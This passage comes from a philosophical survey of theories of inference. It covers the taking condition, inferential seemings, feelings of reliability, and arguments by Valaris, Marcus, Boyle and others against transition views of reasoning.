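Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from n down to 1. One reader doesn't see how the formula follows but accepts it in order to keep up. Another sees that dividing 10! by 7! cancels everything from 7 downwards and leaves 10 × 9 × 8. Only the second reader has what Chudnoff calls an inferential seeming, in which she sees how the conclusion follows. The first takes out "an additional epistemic loan", for instance by trusting the textbook's author. Hardy would be relying on Ramanujan in the same way, so this ordinary case supports the testimony test without involving surgery.

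Chudnoff thinks that an account of inferential seemings has to explain four things about them:

- If a person draws a conclusion because she sees how it follows, her belief rests on the premises alone.
- Her seeming also gives her some justification for believing that the premises support the conclusion.
- The conclusion need not strike her as true in its own right. There are as many ways to choose 7 numbers from 10 as to choose 3, and someone may see this directly, because picking three to keep is picking seven to leave. Someone else may see only that it follows from the formula.
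- She may see how the conclusion follows and yet not draw it, perhaps because someone calls her name.

A simple intuition that the premises support the conclusion can explain the last three of these but not the first. The natural response to such an intuition is to believe that the premises support the conclusion, and using that belief to reach the conclusion would add a premise, as Achilles did. Chudnoff therefore compares inferential seemings to indirect requests. A visitor who tells her host "I am freezing" describes how she feels and thereby asks him to turn down the air conditioning. In the same way, he suggests, an intuition can inform a thinker that the premises support the conclusion and thereby command her to infer it from them. Because the command is to infer from those premises, obeying it adds no new premise.

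Chudnoff admits that no familiar explanation of indirect requests carries over to intuitions. The host may infer what his visitor wants, but if the thinker had to infer the command, the regress would return. No convention governs intuitions, and they don't seem to be ambiguous. Chudnoff appeals instead to context. An equilateral triangle on its own seems to point in any of three directions, but it seems to point in just one when suitably arranged triangles surround it. An intuition might likewise get its directing force from the thinker's acceptance of the premises and her interest in the conclusion. The comparison makes it plausible that context changes what an experience is like, but it does little to show that context can make an intuition a command. The command also doesn't help with the commitment test, since a person can receive an order without being committed to thinking it a good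 one.

### Sensing a meaning and feeling a step to be reliable

Nes (2015), in *The Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, contrasts ordinary inferences with gut feelings. When he sees his partner's car outside and infers that she is home, he is aware that his conclusion has something to do with the car. His example of a gut feeling is a firefighter who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water where the fire seemed to be. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. Without knowing why, the firefighter ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He had noticed the heat and the quiet, but he attributed his decision to a sixth sense.

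Being able to justify the judgement afterwards isn't enough for this awareness. Suppose a hypnotist had taught the firefighter which signs indicate such a danger, but had made him unable to remember them until someone questioned him. He could then have defended his order, but he would still have given it on a hunch.

Nes proposes that someone making an inference senses the presumed fact as meaning that the conclusion is true. He uses "mean" in the sense the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as when smoke means fire. Smoke means fire in this sense only if there is a fire and the smoke is suitably connected with it, whereas three rings of a bus's bell can mean, by convention, that the bus is full even when it isn't. A reasoner can still be wrong when she senses one thing as meaning another.

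This fits the way people talk about inferences. If someone says, "Clinton is visiting Iowa, so she'll run," a natural objection is that her visit doesn't mean she'll run. It would be absurd to accept the objection and still infer from her visit that she'll run. The idea also explains a reluctance that the notion of support does not. Someone whose lottery ticket has a 0.99999 chance of losing has excellent evidence that it will lose. Yet many people hesitate to conclude flatly that it will, just as they hesitate to say that the odds mean it will lose.

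Broome suggests that the reasoner believes that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. This works less well if "if" has its weakest logical sense. In that sense, a detective who already knows who did it can accept "if P, then he did it" for any P at all, even when P is irrelevant to the crime and he would not infer the culprit's guilt from it.

The sense of meaning does well on Hlobil's tests. Nes makes it enough like belief to commit the reasoner, who is mistaken if the car doesn't mean that his partner is home. He also compares it to understanding speech in one's own language, and telling someone what a French sentence means doesn't enable her to hear that meaning in the words. The sense is immediate, as this kind of understanding is, so a person doesn't reach it by conscious inference. This stops the regress about where takings come from, but it leaves open what the sense does.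 If Nes concludes that his partner is home from the car's presence and its meaning that she is home, the sense seems to be a premise. And since a thing can naturally mean only what is true, anyone who takes the car to mean that she is home has already accepted the conclusion.

Shea proposes something simpler, a feeling of reliability that accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. He models it on the feelings people use to monitor their own mental processes. In some experiments, people judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting mainly left or right, then report their confidence. Their confidence tracks their accuracy fairly well, and it affects whether they will pay for more information. People also have a feeling of knowing, which predicts whether they will recall something. Infants and some animals seem to monitor themselves in similar ways, although they lack concepts such as memory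 and accuracy.

Psychologists have studied a similar feeling about the conclusions of reasoning. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The more right a first answer feels, the less people think about it further. This "feeling of rightness" is an imperfect guide because it depends largely on how easily the answer comes to mind, but it also tends to be stronger when the inference is valid.

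Shea's hypothesis is that a separate feeling attaches to the step itself. He illustrates it with two valid inferences about coloured cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Most people find the inference about the green card smoother, and Shea suggests that it feels more reliable. With experience, a pattern of inference that leads to contradictions, disappointed expectations or puzzled looks from other people comes to feel less reliable. This could explain why students who happily affirm the consequent at the start of a logic course become wary of it. Steps that don't depend on logical form can also feel reliable, such as the step from "it's a whale" to "it's a mammal".

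Shea's account avoids the regress because thinking of the premises triggers both the feeling and the tendency to draw the conclusion, without further inference. The thinker does not have to justify the feeling, which only has to track reliability well enough to be useful. The account also suits children and animals better than one that requires beliefs about whether the premises support the conclusion.

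But the feeling is a poor candidate for a taking in Hlobil's sense. It probably passes the testimony test, since being told that a pattern is good doesn't immediately make it feel reliable. It fails the commitment test, because a student can learn to distrust the feeling in a multiple-choice exam, and Shea allows that people sometimes infer despite a feeling of unreliability. Different inferences can also produce the same feeling, so it is at most a crude sign that some step or other is safe. Shea doesn't claim that the feeling turns a causal transition into an inference. The experiments he relies on mostly measure confidence in answers, so the existence of a feeling about the step itself remains a conjecture.

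### Takings that belong to the inference

In his own proposal, Hlobil models inferring on judging. A person can consider the thought that it rained without judging that it did. According to Frege, to judge it is to acknowledge the thought as true. This acknowledgement is a way of relating to the thought, which Hlobil calls attaching doxastic force to it. It can't be a further judgement, "it is true that it rained", because that would need acknowledging in turn. Similarly, he holds that to infer is to attach inferential force to a whole argument, both premises and conclusion. Taking the premises to support the conclusion is something a person does in inferring, rather than a separate belief with its own content.

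Hlobil holds that nobody can believe an argument's premises, attach inferential force to the argument and still fail to believe its conclusion. On this view, the man in the rain case can avoid believing the conclusion only by giving up a premise or by not making the inference.

The account passes both tests. Hlobil says that attaching inferential force conflicts with the thought that the premises don't support the conclusion, just as judging that it rained conflicts with the thought that it didn't. And Hardy can get a belief about an argument from testimony, but he has to attach inferential force himself. The regress doesn't start, because the taking and the inference are one act. But, as Blake-Turner complains, inferential force remains obscure. Hlobil tells us that it does exactly what his tests require, but beyond that he says little about what it is.

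Blake-Turner keeps takings as mental representations but denies that they come before the inference. He argues that adding a taking to the causes of a conclusion doesn't make the step rational. In his example, Neville believes some premises and takes them to support a conclusion, and these states together cause him to believe it, but by a fluke. If being moved by premises alone is merely mechanical, it is hard to see why being moved by premises and a taking would be any better.

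On Blake-Turner's account, the premise-beliefs cause the conclusion-belief, and this transition constitutes the taking, just as kicking a ball into the net constitutes scoring a goal. He also compares inferring to promising. Someone who nods when asked to promise to deliver a message thereby commits herself to delivering it. She doesn't need a prior commitment, or even the thought "I hereby commit". Likewise, someone who draws a conclusion thereby commits herself to the premises supporting it.

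People sometimes decide beforehand that their evidence supports a conclusion. Blake-Turner treats such a decision as another premise, and holds that the inference from the enlarged set of premises still constitutes its own taking. His view handles the testimony test well, because Ramanujan's testimony can give Hardy only a premise. It also meets the commitment test, because the transition to the conclusion creates the commitment.

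It is less clear why this commitment should involve representing anything. McHugh and Way point out that believing something commits a person to many of its logical consequences without making her believe each of them. If drawing a conclusion commits her in the same way, it meets their commitment condition without involving a taking. Blake-Turner also leaves open whether anyone can list informative conditions for when a transition creates the commitment. Without such a list, his account doesn't help much with disputed cases, such as whether the infant who switches on the light with her head has committed herself to anything.

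Kietzmann (2018), in *Inference and the taking condition*, rejects both the appeal to rules and attempts to find a harmless role for a separate belief. He treats the taking as an aspect of believing. On his view, to believe something is to take it to be true and to take oneself to believe it. When a person believes something because of an inference, believing it is also taking her reasons to support it, so the inference needs no extra belief. The view fits both tests, since denying that the reasons support the belief would conflict with the belief itself, while testimony would only add another belief. But reasoning from suppositions is a problem for the view. Someone who supposes that Jane had a beer and works out that Jeremy will be upset has made an inference but believes neither thing, so there is no belief for the taking to be an aspect of. Kietzmann would have to find a similar aspect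 in supposing.

Peacocke restricts his account to deductive inference. He introduces two new relations, one among contents and the other among mental actions, and holds that a thinker makes a deductive inference when the two are properly coordinated. This attractively connects the argument, which consists of contents, with the activity of going through it. But if the thinker has to recognize the relation among the contents and then act accordingly, the Tortoise can ask how she gets from recognizing it to acting. If the coordination merely happens in her, it might be as accidental as Neville's fluke. The account does well on Hlobil's tests if the coordination itself puts the thinker in conflict with denying that the premises support the conclusion, and if she can't achieve it on someone else's word.

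### What a taking is about

Philosophers also disagree about whether a taking concerns only the contents of the premises and conclusion or the thinker as well. On a minimal view, Hermione takes the claims about Harry's recommendations to support the claim that burritos are delicious, and the taking isn't about her own mind. On Neta's earlier account, as Hlobil reports it, to infer that burritos are delicious she must judge, roughly, that her belief in the premises justifies her belief in the conclusion. A robust view of this kind ties inference closely to self-knowledge, since anyone who infers must know, or be in a position to know, what attitudes she holds. Kietzmann leans the same way, since he thinks believing something includes taking oneself to believe it.

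One argument for the robust view is that Hermione may have to keep track of whether she believes her premises or only supposes them. The premises support the same conclusion either way, but she should believe the conclusion only if she believes the premises. Defenders of the minimal view can reply that believing and supposing already affect her later thinking differently, without her having to represent the difference. The arguments for the taking condition don't seem to require more than the minimal view. Someone who infers a conclusion while denying that the premises support it is at odds with herself because of what she thinks about the premises and the conclusion, even if she has no view about her own beliefs.

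### Before the conclusion or in drawing it

Some of these candidates add an item before the conclusion. A separate belief about support, whether explicit or tacit, is one such item. Chudnoff's seeming is another, since a person can have it without drawing the conclusion. Shea's feeling is a third, though it only adjusts a tendency that the premises have already set off. Nes's sense of meaning is harder to place, because he describes it as something a person has in drawing the conclusion, but it must already be there to explain why she draws it.

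Hlobil, Blake-Turner and Kietzmann add nothing beforehand. They place the taking in the act of inferring, in what the inference constitutes or in the resulting belief. Peacocke's account belongs with theirs if the coordinated relations simply make up the inference, but not if the thinker must first grasp how the contents are related. (On a related group of views, the conclusion itself contains the taking.)

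If a taking comes before the inference, it can explain why the thinker draws the conclusion, but defenders of this view have to explain how it leads her there without becoming a premise. Accounts that add no prior taking avoid that problem by giving up part of what Boghossian wanted. He required the man in the rain case to conclude that the streets are wet because he takes his premises to support this. Hlobil explicitly drops this "because" and defends only the claim that the man takes his premises to support the conclusion. On Blake-Turner's account, the man's beliefs about the rain explain why he reaches the conclusion, and his taking explains only why reaching it counts as an inference.

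## The argument that transitions cannot explain rational connection

Most philosophers who disagree about takings still agree that reasoning is a movement from some attitudes to another. A few think that this shared picture is what causes the trouble. The case against it can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. A person who reasons holds her conclusion in the light of her premises.
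2. A transition view has only two things to offer, namely attitudes that occur in a certain order and a link between them.
3. If the link lies outside the thinker's view, it explains why she reaches the conclusion but not why the conclusion is rational for her.
4. If the link is a further attitude of hers, it joins the sequence, and something must link it to the conclusion in turn.
5. So no transition view explains the rational connection between premises and conclusion.

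No philosopher seems to have published the argument in this form, or directed it at "transition" views under that name. It combines points that several people have made separately. The closest published version is Matthew Boyle's commentary on Valaris's *What Reasoning Might Be*. Boyle imagines someone who infers from the rain that the streets are getting wet. Her premises might cause her to believe this by a deviant route, without her seeing any reason in them to accept it. Premise 1 describes what would be missing in that case.

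Boyle then raises a dilemma about what is missing. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, then either the belief becomes another premise, which starts Carroll's regress, or it helps in some way that nobody has explained. The belief also would not rule out deviant routes. Premise 4 comes from this half of the dilemma. If what is missing is only a disposition to go from the premises to the conclusion, she could have it without any insight into how they are connected, which is the point of premise 3. Premise 2 extends the dilemma further than Boyle did, because he was asking what a taking could be, not whether reasoning is a transition. Closer to the general claim are Valaris and Eric Marcus, who object to causal processes and dispositions as such.

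A case from Barbara Winters shows what premise 1 requires. A man knows that he is superstitious and that a black cat crossing his path is no reason to expect a bad day. But when a cat does cross his path, he can't help being convinced that the day will go badly, and he admits that the cat is why. Winters thought he had made an inference. Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, denies this, because the man's recognition that the conviction is irrational has no effect on it. The man can explain his conviction by pointing to the cat, but he doesn't hold it in light of the cat.

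The argument also depends on the unstated premise that every link is either something the thinker is unaware of or a further attitude of hers.

### Mary and the snake

Mary comes across a snake. She knows that it is an asp viper, and that if it is an asp viper it is venomous, and she concludes that it is venomous. Valaris thinks she can know this conclusion by reasoning only if she also knows that it follows from the other two facts. His opponents think reasoning to a conclusion is just coming to believe it through the right causes. Valaris asks what Mary's belief that the conclusion follows could contribute to such a causal process.

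The belief that the conclusion follows from the premises might be one more cause of the conclusion. Valaris says that this would make it another premise, but not every belief that helps cause a conclusion is a premise. If Mary's belief that she is alone on the path makes her concentrate, for example, it helps cause her conclusion but isn't one of her premises. Her belief about what follows, though, has to help through its content about the premises and the conclusion. It is hard to see how a belief could do that without being something she reasons from.

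Perhaps, then, the belief is an enabling condition. Oxygen doesn't light a match, but a struck match won't light without it. Similarly, Mary's belief about what follows might allow her other two beliefs to produce the conclusion. Valaris asks why they would need this help, given that beliefs often cause other beliefs without it. A defender could reply that we only call the process "reasoning" when the extra belief is present. Valaris answers that this makes the requirement true by definition and doesn't explain why reasoning should involve such a belief. A belief about support could also enable an association, so enabling a transition isn't enough to make it reasoning.

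The last option is that Mary's belief about what follows leads her to the conclusion indirectly. It might lead her to think that she ought to believe the snake is venomous, and this thought might then lead her to believe it. These two new steps also need explaining. If they are reasoning, each needs its own belief about what follows, and the regress starts again. If they aren't, Mary can legitimately get from one belief to another without any belief about what follows, and Valaris asks why she couldn't have gone directly from her belief about the snake's species to the belief that it is venomous. This is the most persuasive part of his case because it applies to any indirect route, whatever beliefs it includes.

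Mary's case gives good support to premise 4, but it doesn't establish Valaris's conclusion that reasoning is not a causal process. Wedgwood and Broome, among others, hold that reasoning is causal and doesn't require the belief. To rule out their view, Valaris needs premise 3, and he argues for something like it in *What Reasoning Might Be*. Someone who knows that Socrates is human, and that if he is human he is mortal, may be disposed to conclude that he is mortal. Valaris says that this disposition needs explaining as much as the conclusion does. The explanation must also show why moving from the premises to the conclusion is rational from the thinker's own point of view, and a disposition alone doesn't show that.

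### Premises that never meet

Marcus, in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, uses an example to show that a mind can be fragmented, so that no single part of it has all the premises in view. Bob is making a frittata for a neighbourhood supper and trying to fish a bit of eggshell out of the bowl when his boss calls to say that he must fly to Duluth right away. Bob is furious, and he chases the eggshell for another full minute before he realizes that there is no longer any point, although he already knew everything he needed to know in order to stop. This can also happen without strong feelings. Someone who knows that he has been to Switzerland and that Switzerland is landlocked might still say that he has never been to a landlocked country, because he hasn't put the two facts together.

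These cases matter because transition views usually describe the premises as attitudes the person has. In Dietrich and Staras's model, for example, a rule applies as soon as a person's attitudes include all its premises. Bob's attitudes included them for a minute, but he drew no conclusion. Zoe Jenkin, another commentator on Valaris's paper, gives a well-known example in which the philosopher David Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that the railway ran north to south, and that the two were parallel.

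So the premises have to come together in the person's thinking. If one passenger knows that the Leeds train leaves from platform 4, and another knows that platform 4 is closed, neither can yet infer that the Leeds train has a problem. Bob was in much the same position, because although he held both premises, they had not come together in his thinking.

Tyler Burge's view, as Marcus reports it, is that a disposition to respond immediately joins beliefs in one mind. If a woman believes two things and learns that they entail a third, she is disposed to believe the third at once, whereas learning what a stranger's beliefs entail has no such effect on her. Marcus objects that a demon might have given her blind dispositions that mirror logical relations perfectly. She would always arrive at the right beliefs, but she might not understand that whatever a truth implies must be true. He makes a similar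 point about Carroll's Tortoise. If the Tortoise suddenly found himself believing the conclusion once the list in the notebook reached a certain length, the belief would have happened to him without his inferring it.

Marcus also argues from what he calls rational necessity. Suppose someone is clear about her premises and clear that they imply a certain conclusion, has all this in mind together, and won't give up the premises. Marcus thinks she then cannot fail to believe the conclusion. Causal mechanisms can always break down, so no mechanism could make this failure strictly impossible. The weak point is the phrase "in mind together". Whenever someone seems to have the premises clearly in mind and still doesn't draw the conclusion, Marcus can say that she didn't really have them in mind together. Unless there is an independent way to tell, a causal theorist can fairly suspect that the failure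 is impossible only because of how Marcus describes the case.

Transition views can allow for fragmentation by requiring that the premises be available jointly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum already say that a built-in rule operates only if nothing interferes, and Bob's rage interferes. Nothing interferes in the Swiss case, but a belief that nobody has called to mind has not yet entered into any process. The real disagreement is about what explains the unity of a mind. Burge explains it by the mind's dispositions to reason, while Marcus thinks that reasoning already presupposes this unity, which he explains by the person's consciousness of the beliefs as her own.

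### Mental ballistics

David Jenkins's objection concerns what the thinker does. Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't "blind"*, asks how people can be active in forming their beliefs when nobody can believe something at will. People can settle questions for themselves, which is different from, say, hiring a hypnotist to give them a belief. But to believe something is to treat it as true, and what is true is not up to the believer. For the same reason, when people come to believe a conclusion by inferring it, they do not infer it at will.

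The natural answer is that they do it by reasoning. Jenkins thinks the usual causal account makes this answer hard to see. On that account, a thinker infers when accepting one thing causes her, in the right way, to accept another. This leads us to look for her own contribution in what came before the conclusion. She can gather evidence and turn her mind to the question, and then the belief either comes or it doesn't. He calls this picture "mental ballistics", since the thinker aims and fires but has no part in what happens afterward.

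If this is right, it strengthens premise 3, because a link that operates outside the thinker's view also operates without her. But Jenkins admits he has found no argument that forces the causal theorist to accept the ballistic picture, only a natural and tempting train of thought. The causal theorist can resist it. When a man walks to the shop because he wants beer, his desire causes him to walk, but he is still the one who walks. Jenkins can't reply that the walker could have chosen otherwise at will while the reasoner could not, since he himself holds that reasoners never infer at will when they come to believe something. His argument gives a reason to hope for a better account of inference, but it doesn't show that the causal account is false.

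### Reasoning without seeing the reasons

One could resist the argument by denying premise 1. Siegel holds that people regularly infer things without representing what they are responding to, or why. Her example is a pizza eater who doesn't know what has put her off the pizza. If this eater has made an inference, then a person can infer without seeing her premises as reasons.

The critics of transition views have mostly limited their claims to exclude such cases. Valaris describes a spectator at a football match who comes to believe that a goal has just been scored. The belief rests on what the spectator sees and on his knowledge of the rules, but Valaris counts it as believing for a reason and not as reasoning, because the spectator never considers the matter. Marcus likewise excludes the cleverness of dogs, although he remarks that Border Collies are far better than Basset Hounds at getting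 out of trouble. Siegel's reply therefore succeeds if the argument is about all inference, but it has little force if the argument is only about explicit reasoning, in which a person considers her premises and draws a conclusion from them.

Anyone who denies premise 1 must also find another way to distinguish inference from association. Siegel's criterion is that in inference, the quality of the conclusion depends on the quality of the states that led to it. *Associative Inferential Transitions, or One Problem with Siegel's Response Hypothesis* objects that some associative transitions show the same dependence, although Siegel regards inference and association as mutually exclusive.

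A milder response is to keep premise 1 but weaken its requirement. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests that humans and other animals use inference to get an accurate and coherent picture of the world, and that there is an unreflective way of taking premises to support a conclusion. An infant or a crow might then satisfy premise 1. But a weaker requirement is easier for a suitable disposition to meet, which makes premise 3 harder to defend.

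### Competence and built-in rules

Premise 3 depends on what it means for a conclusion to be "rational for" someone. It could mean that her belief is well founded. In that sense, a link can make her belief rational even if she knows nothing about the link. People who see a mug in front of them can rationally believe that it is there without knowing how vision works. Valaris himself appeals to the familiar idea that a belief based on perception is not justified by the perceiver's grasp of a good argument for it. A defender of competence can similarly say that Mary's belief about the venom is well founded because she is good at this kind of step, whether or not she has any view about what makes her good at it.

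Koziolek, in *Inferring as a way of knowing*, proposes that one belief rationally causes another when the causation is of a sort that produces knowledge or could produce it. This directly answers premise 3, since such a link does more than make the conclusion occur. To cover bad inferences, he also counts cases where beliefs cause another belief deviantly, provided this leads the believer to think, mistakenly, that they caused it rationally. This addition has an odd consequence for Margo, whose brain lesion leads her from the belief that her coffee is bitter to the belief that Vincent Gallo loves shellfish. If the same process also convinced her that the first belief had rationally caused the second, then on his account she would have inferred the second from the first.

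"Rational for her" could also mean that the conclusion makes sense from her perspective. Valaris has this in mind when he asks for an explanation from the thinker's own point of view, and competence is not obviously enough to provide one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that built-in rules are enough. They hold that a transition guided by such a rule is already an implicit taking. Smithies objects with a kind of machine that Jerry Fodor described, which changes symbols purely according to their shapes but is designed so that the changes correspond to valid arguments. Smithies finds it intuitive that someone could build such a machine without building a rational thinker capable of genuine inference.

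Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might answer that the machine lacks thoughts, and that a creature with thoughts and the same rules would be reasoning. Their own radical logician, who keeps reasoning by modus ponens while rejecting it, is a harder case for them. It may be fair to describe her conflict by saying that she implicitly takes each step to be good, but that doesn't make the conclusions sensible from her standpoint, because she regards the steps as mistakes.

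Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it is about how things look to the thinker, but doubtful if it is about whether a belief is well founded. The argument has to use the same notion throughout, so on the plausible reading premise 1 must mean that anyone who reasons reaches conclusions that make sense to her in light of her premises. The pizza eater is evidence against that. No single notion makes both premises true of inference in general. Both remain plausible for explicit reasoning if they are about how things look to the thinker, and in that case competence and built-in rules need some supplement.

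### Rule-following as a stopping point

Boghossian can accept that blind mechanisms and further beliefs both fail, and reply that following a rule is neither of these and is unanalysable. Valaris thinks this reply doesn't help, because rules have the wrong subject matter. A rule of reasoning that corresponds to modus ponens might be that if you may rationally believe p, and may rationally believe that if p then q, then other things being equal you may believe q. This rule is about beliefs and permissions, but someone working out whether Socrates is mortal is thinking about Socrates. To get from the rule to the conclusion that he is mortal, she would have to apply it to her own beliefs, which brings back the regress. Replacing the rule with a statement about the world, such as that whatever is red is coloured, doesn't help either, because a generalization of that kind contains no instruction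 about what to do.

Zoe Jenkin replies that a reasoner can reach conclusions about the world by following rules about her beliefs, and that doing so may be how she appreciates that her premises support her conclusion. Valaris answers that such a rule gives the reasoner only a judgment about what to believe, and she still has to get from that judgment to the belief. If that step takes reasoning, the account is circular, and if it happens automatically, the rule contributed nothing.

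This answer assumes that a person follows a rule by first working out what it requires of her and then doing it. Broome and Boghossian both deny this, so Valaris has not refuted the view that rule-following is basic. But the argument is meant to show that transition views fail to explain the rational connection, and if nobody can analyse rule-following, appealing to it does not explain much. Boghossian can keep his view of what reasoning is, but he has to concede most of the argument's point about explanation.

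### Between a blind link and a further belief

The remaining reply accepts all four premises, at least for explicit reasoning, but rejects the unstated step. There may be links that neither lie outside the thinker's view nor add another attitude to the sequence. Boyle himself thinks there must be such links. He compares reasoning with other things people do with understanding, such as believing. Believing something includes regarding it as true, without a second belief that it is true. Boyle suggests that a reasoner's insight into her premises is likewise a manner of thinking, not a further thought. He admits that an adverb such as "comprehendingly" names this manner of thinking without explaining it, and that he has no account of his own.

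Shea offers a feeling of reliability as an intermediate position between causal processes and beliefs about them, though he doesn't think the feeling alone makes a transition something the thinker does. Blake-Turner's proposal is a better intermediate position, because it treats the taking as neither a blind mechanism nor an extra item before the conclusion.

Blake-Turner's view is still a transition view. So is any view on which a person reasons when she moves from premises to conclusion comprehendingly, since "comprehendingly" can serve as the linking condition L. This analysis is poor, but the argument doesn't exclude it. The argument therefore counts against two families of transition view as accounts of explicit reasoning. One builds the link entirely from mechanisms that the thinker need not understand, and the other adds a belief about support to the causes of the conclusion. Views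 that treat understanding as a feature of the movement itself are unaffected, though their defenders still need to explain what this understanding is.

### The same demands on the critics

The critics of transition views need such an account too. Valaris explains how Mary reaches her conclusion by assuming that she has an ability to keep her beliefs in line with modus ponens. He says that such abilities work largely unconsciously and may be innate or trained. On his account, her belief that the conclusion follows comes along with the conclusion, because she has a capacity to know her own mind, and he calls this belief, in a sense, a by-product. So Mary gets from the snake's species to its venom through just the kind of link that premise 3 describes. Valaris can say that she isn't reasoning unless she also believes that the conclusion follows, but that belief doesn't explain how she got to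 the conclusion.

In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris describes reasoning as ruling out possibilities. Zoe Jenkin imagines two people who each believe that Rover is the name of Sally's pet and that Sally's pet is a dog. One puts these beliefs together and concludes that Rover is a dog. The other never puts them together, but reaches the same conclusion because she associates the name "Rover" with dogs. Both have ruled out the possibility that Rover isn't a dog, and Jenkin objects that the account doesn't distinguish them. Valaris replies that only the first person takes her premises to support the conclusion. He concedes that he can't yet say what it is to bring premises together in one's thinking. In his earlier paper he stipulated that the reasoner is "attentive", which he now calls a placeholder.

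Marcus faces a similar question about Bob, who realizes after a minute with the eggshell that he can stop. If Bob brought his beliefs together because he saw how one bore on the other, he must already have had them together. If they came together only because his anger subsided, something outside his view determined whether he would draw the conclusion. Marcus could say that this event was a precondition of Bob's inference, not part of it. A causal theorist can then say the same about whatever mechanism takes Mary from her premises to her conclusion.

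## Inference as a single judgment

Some critics of transition views think that a reasoner holds her premises and conclusion together in one act or state. On this view, the connection between them is part of what she judges or understands, so nothing else is needed to get her from the premises to the conclusion.

### Believing that the conclusion follows

In *Reasoning and Regress*, Valaris argues that anyone who believes a conclusion by reasoning from premises also believes that the conclusion follows from them. By "follows" he means that the premises are conclusive evidence, good enough to justify outright belief. He holds that this further belief is part of what it is to believe the conclusion by reasoning, and doesn't help cause the belief in the conclusion.

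Valaris starts with reasoning that relies on earlier reasoning. A detective finds a bloody knife in the garden and works out that the butler's guilt follows from its being there. According to Valaris, the detective then has nothing left to do, because believing these two things already amounts to believing that the butler did it. Similarly, Lee Harvey Oswald killed John Kennedy by shooting him and didn't have to do anything else, although many shootings aren't fatal.

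Valaris supports this with a comparison. Someone can sensibly say "This cake is delicious, but I have no desire to eat any", because finding a cake delicious only tends to cause a desire for it. But it sounds incoherent to say "There is a knife in the garden, and it follows that the butler did it, but I don't believe he did it". Valaris infers that the link between accepting that a conclusion follows from the facts and believing it is closer than causation, at least in someone rational and attentive. A mother may admit that the evidence against her son is conclusive and insist that she can't believe he is guilty. Valaris thinks she does believe it but is also in some conflicting state, such as agnosticism about his guilt.

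Not all reasoning can rely on earlier reasoning, so Valaris treats simple steps differently. Mary's logical competence takes her from what she knows about the asp viper to the conclusion that it is venomous. He then derives her belief that this follows from two principles:

- Someone who believes a conclusion by reasoning also believes, without observation or inference, that she holds it for those reasons.
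- A reasoner who believes that certain premises are her reasons for a conclusion also believes that the conclusion follows from them.

The first principle draws on a point by Gareth Evans. Someone asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not his own mind. Valaris adds that he can discover his reasons in the same way, since they are whatever leads him to answer yes.

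The second principle is less secure. Winters's superstitious man keeps his conviction despite his own judgment against it. He is not a counterexample if Valaris is right that he isn't reasoning. But excluding him shows only that a reasoner can't regard her step as bad. Valaris needs her to believe that the step is good, and she might have no view about it at all.

### Ruling out possibilities

In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris explains in more detail how believing that a conclusion follows could amount to believing the conclusion. He thinks of believing something as ruling out the possibilities in which it is false. Let W be the set of possibilities that a thinker leaves open, R the set in which her premises are true, and C the set in which the conclusion is true. If she believes the premises, W lies inside R. If she also believes that the conclusion follows, she rules out every possibility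 in R that is not in C. Every possibility left in W is then in C, so she believes the conclusion.

In his example, Alma believes that the roses are red but has never considered whether they are coloured. When she considers it, she sees that nothing could be red without being coloured, so she rules out the roses being red and colourless. She had already ruled out their not being red, so she now believes they are coloured. She has thought only about roses and has not applied a rule about her beliefs.

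Jenkin objected that two people who believe the same premises leave the same possibilities open, even if only one of them has drawn the conclusion. Valaris replied that the possibilities in his account need not be logically consistent or complete. Before Alma considers the matter, she hasn't ruled out colourless red roses, although they could not exist.

In a deeper objection, Boyle imagines seeing a distant figure who looks like his friend Kendra, then remembering that he saw Kendra behind him a moment ago. He rules out at once that the figure is Kendra, but he does so because nobody can move that fast, and he could give that reason if asked. Ruling out a possibility therefore seems to involve the very insight into reasons that Valaris wants to explain. Valaris answers that understanding a statement may be a basic rational capacity that, like perception, doesn't depend on grasping an argument.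 This reply fits the roses example better than the Kendra example, in which Boyle has a reason and knows what it is.

Boyle also doubts that ruling out true premises with a false conclusion amounts to seeing that the conclusion follows from the premises. Nobody would say that 1 + 1 = 2 follows, in the relevant sense, from the fact that roses are red and violets are blue, yet the sum can't be false while those claims about flowers are true. Valaris accepts that someone who really came to believe the sum by recognizing this impossibility would be reasoning from the claims about flowers, however bizarre that seems. His account therefore counts as reasoning the kind of step that Blake-Turner found so bad in the case of cows and the number 79, though Valaris can still call it bad reasoning.

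Tucker criticizes the claim that believing the premises, and believing that the conclusion follows from them, is enough for believing the conclusion. An author may believe every statement in her book, see that their conjunction follows from them, and still think that there must be a mistake somewhere. Valaris replies that she can coherently believe each statement without believing them all together, because she may doubt that accepting each one commits her to the whole. She would be incoherent if she granted that commitment and still did not believe the whole. This reply protects his claim, but "follows" no longer means what it means in logic, and someone who accepts the premises and grants that they commit her to the conclusion is already very close to believing it.

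Valaris and Tucker also disagree about whether the reasoner needs a belief that her premises support her conclusion. Tom believes that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and mean that death is near. He sees them on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, but Tom's conclusion is unjustified. Valaris thinks this is because Tom is unjustified in taking the spots to support it, so taking must be a state that can be unjustified, as belief can. Tucker replies that the spots alone are no evidence of death, and that someone directly aware that her premises entail her conclusion could infer it without also believing that they do. Valaris suspects that the point about evidence explains nothing. If a person's evidence for a conclusion is whatever she could reason from well, then saying that Tom lacks evidence only repeats that his reasoning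 is bad.

### Judging that a belief is justified

Valaris tries to keep the reasoner's attention on the world, whereas Neta (2013), in *What is an inference*, takes an inference to be a judgment about the reasoner's own beliefs. The reasoner judges that her belief in the premises doxastically justifies her belief in the conclusion. A belief is doxastically justified when the person has a good reason for it and holds it for that reason. For example, the alibi doesn't doxastically justify the loyal friend's belief in the accused woman's innocence.

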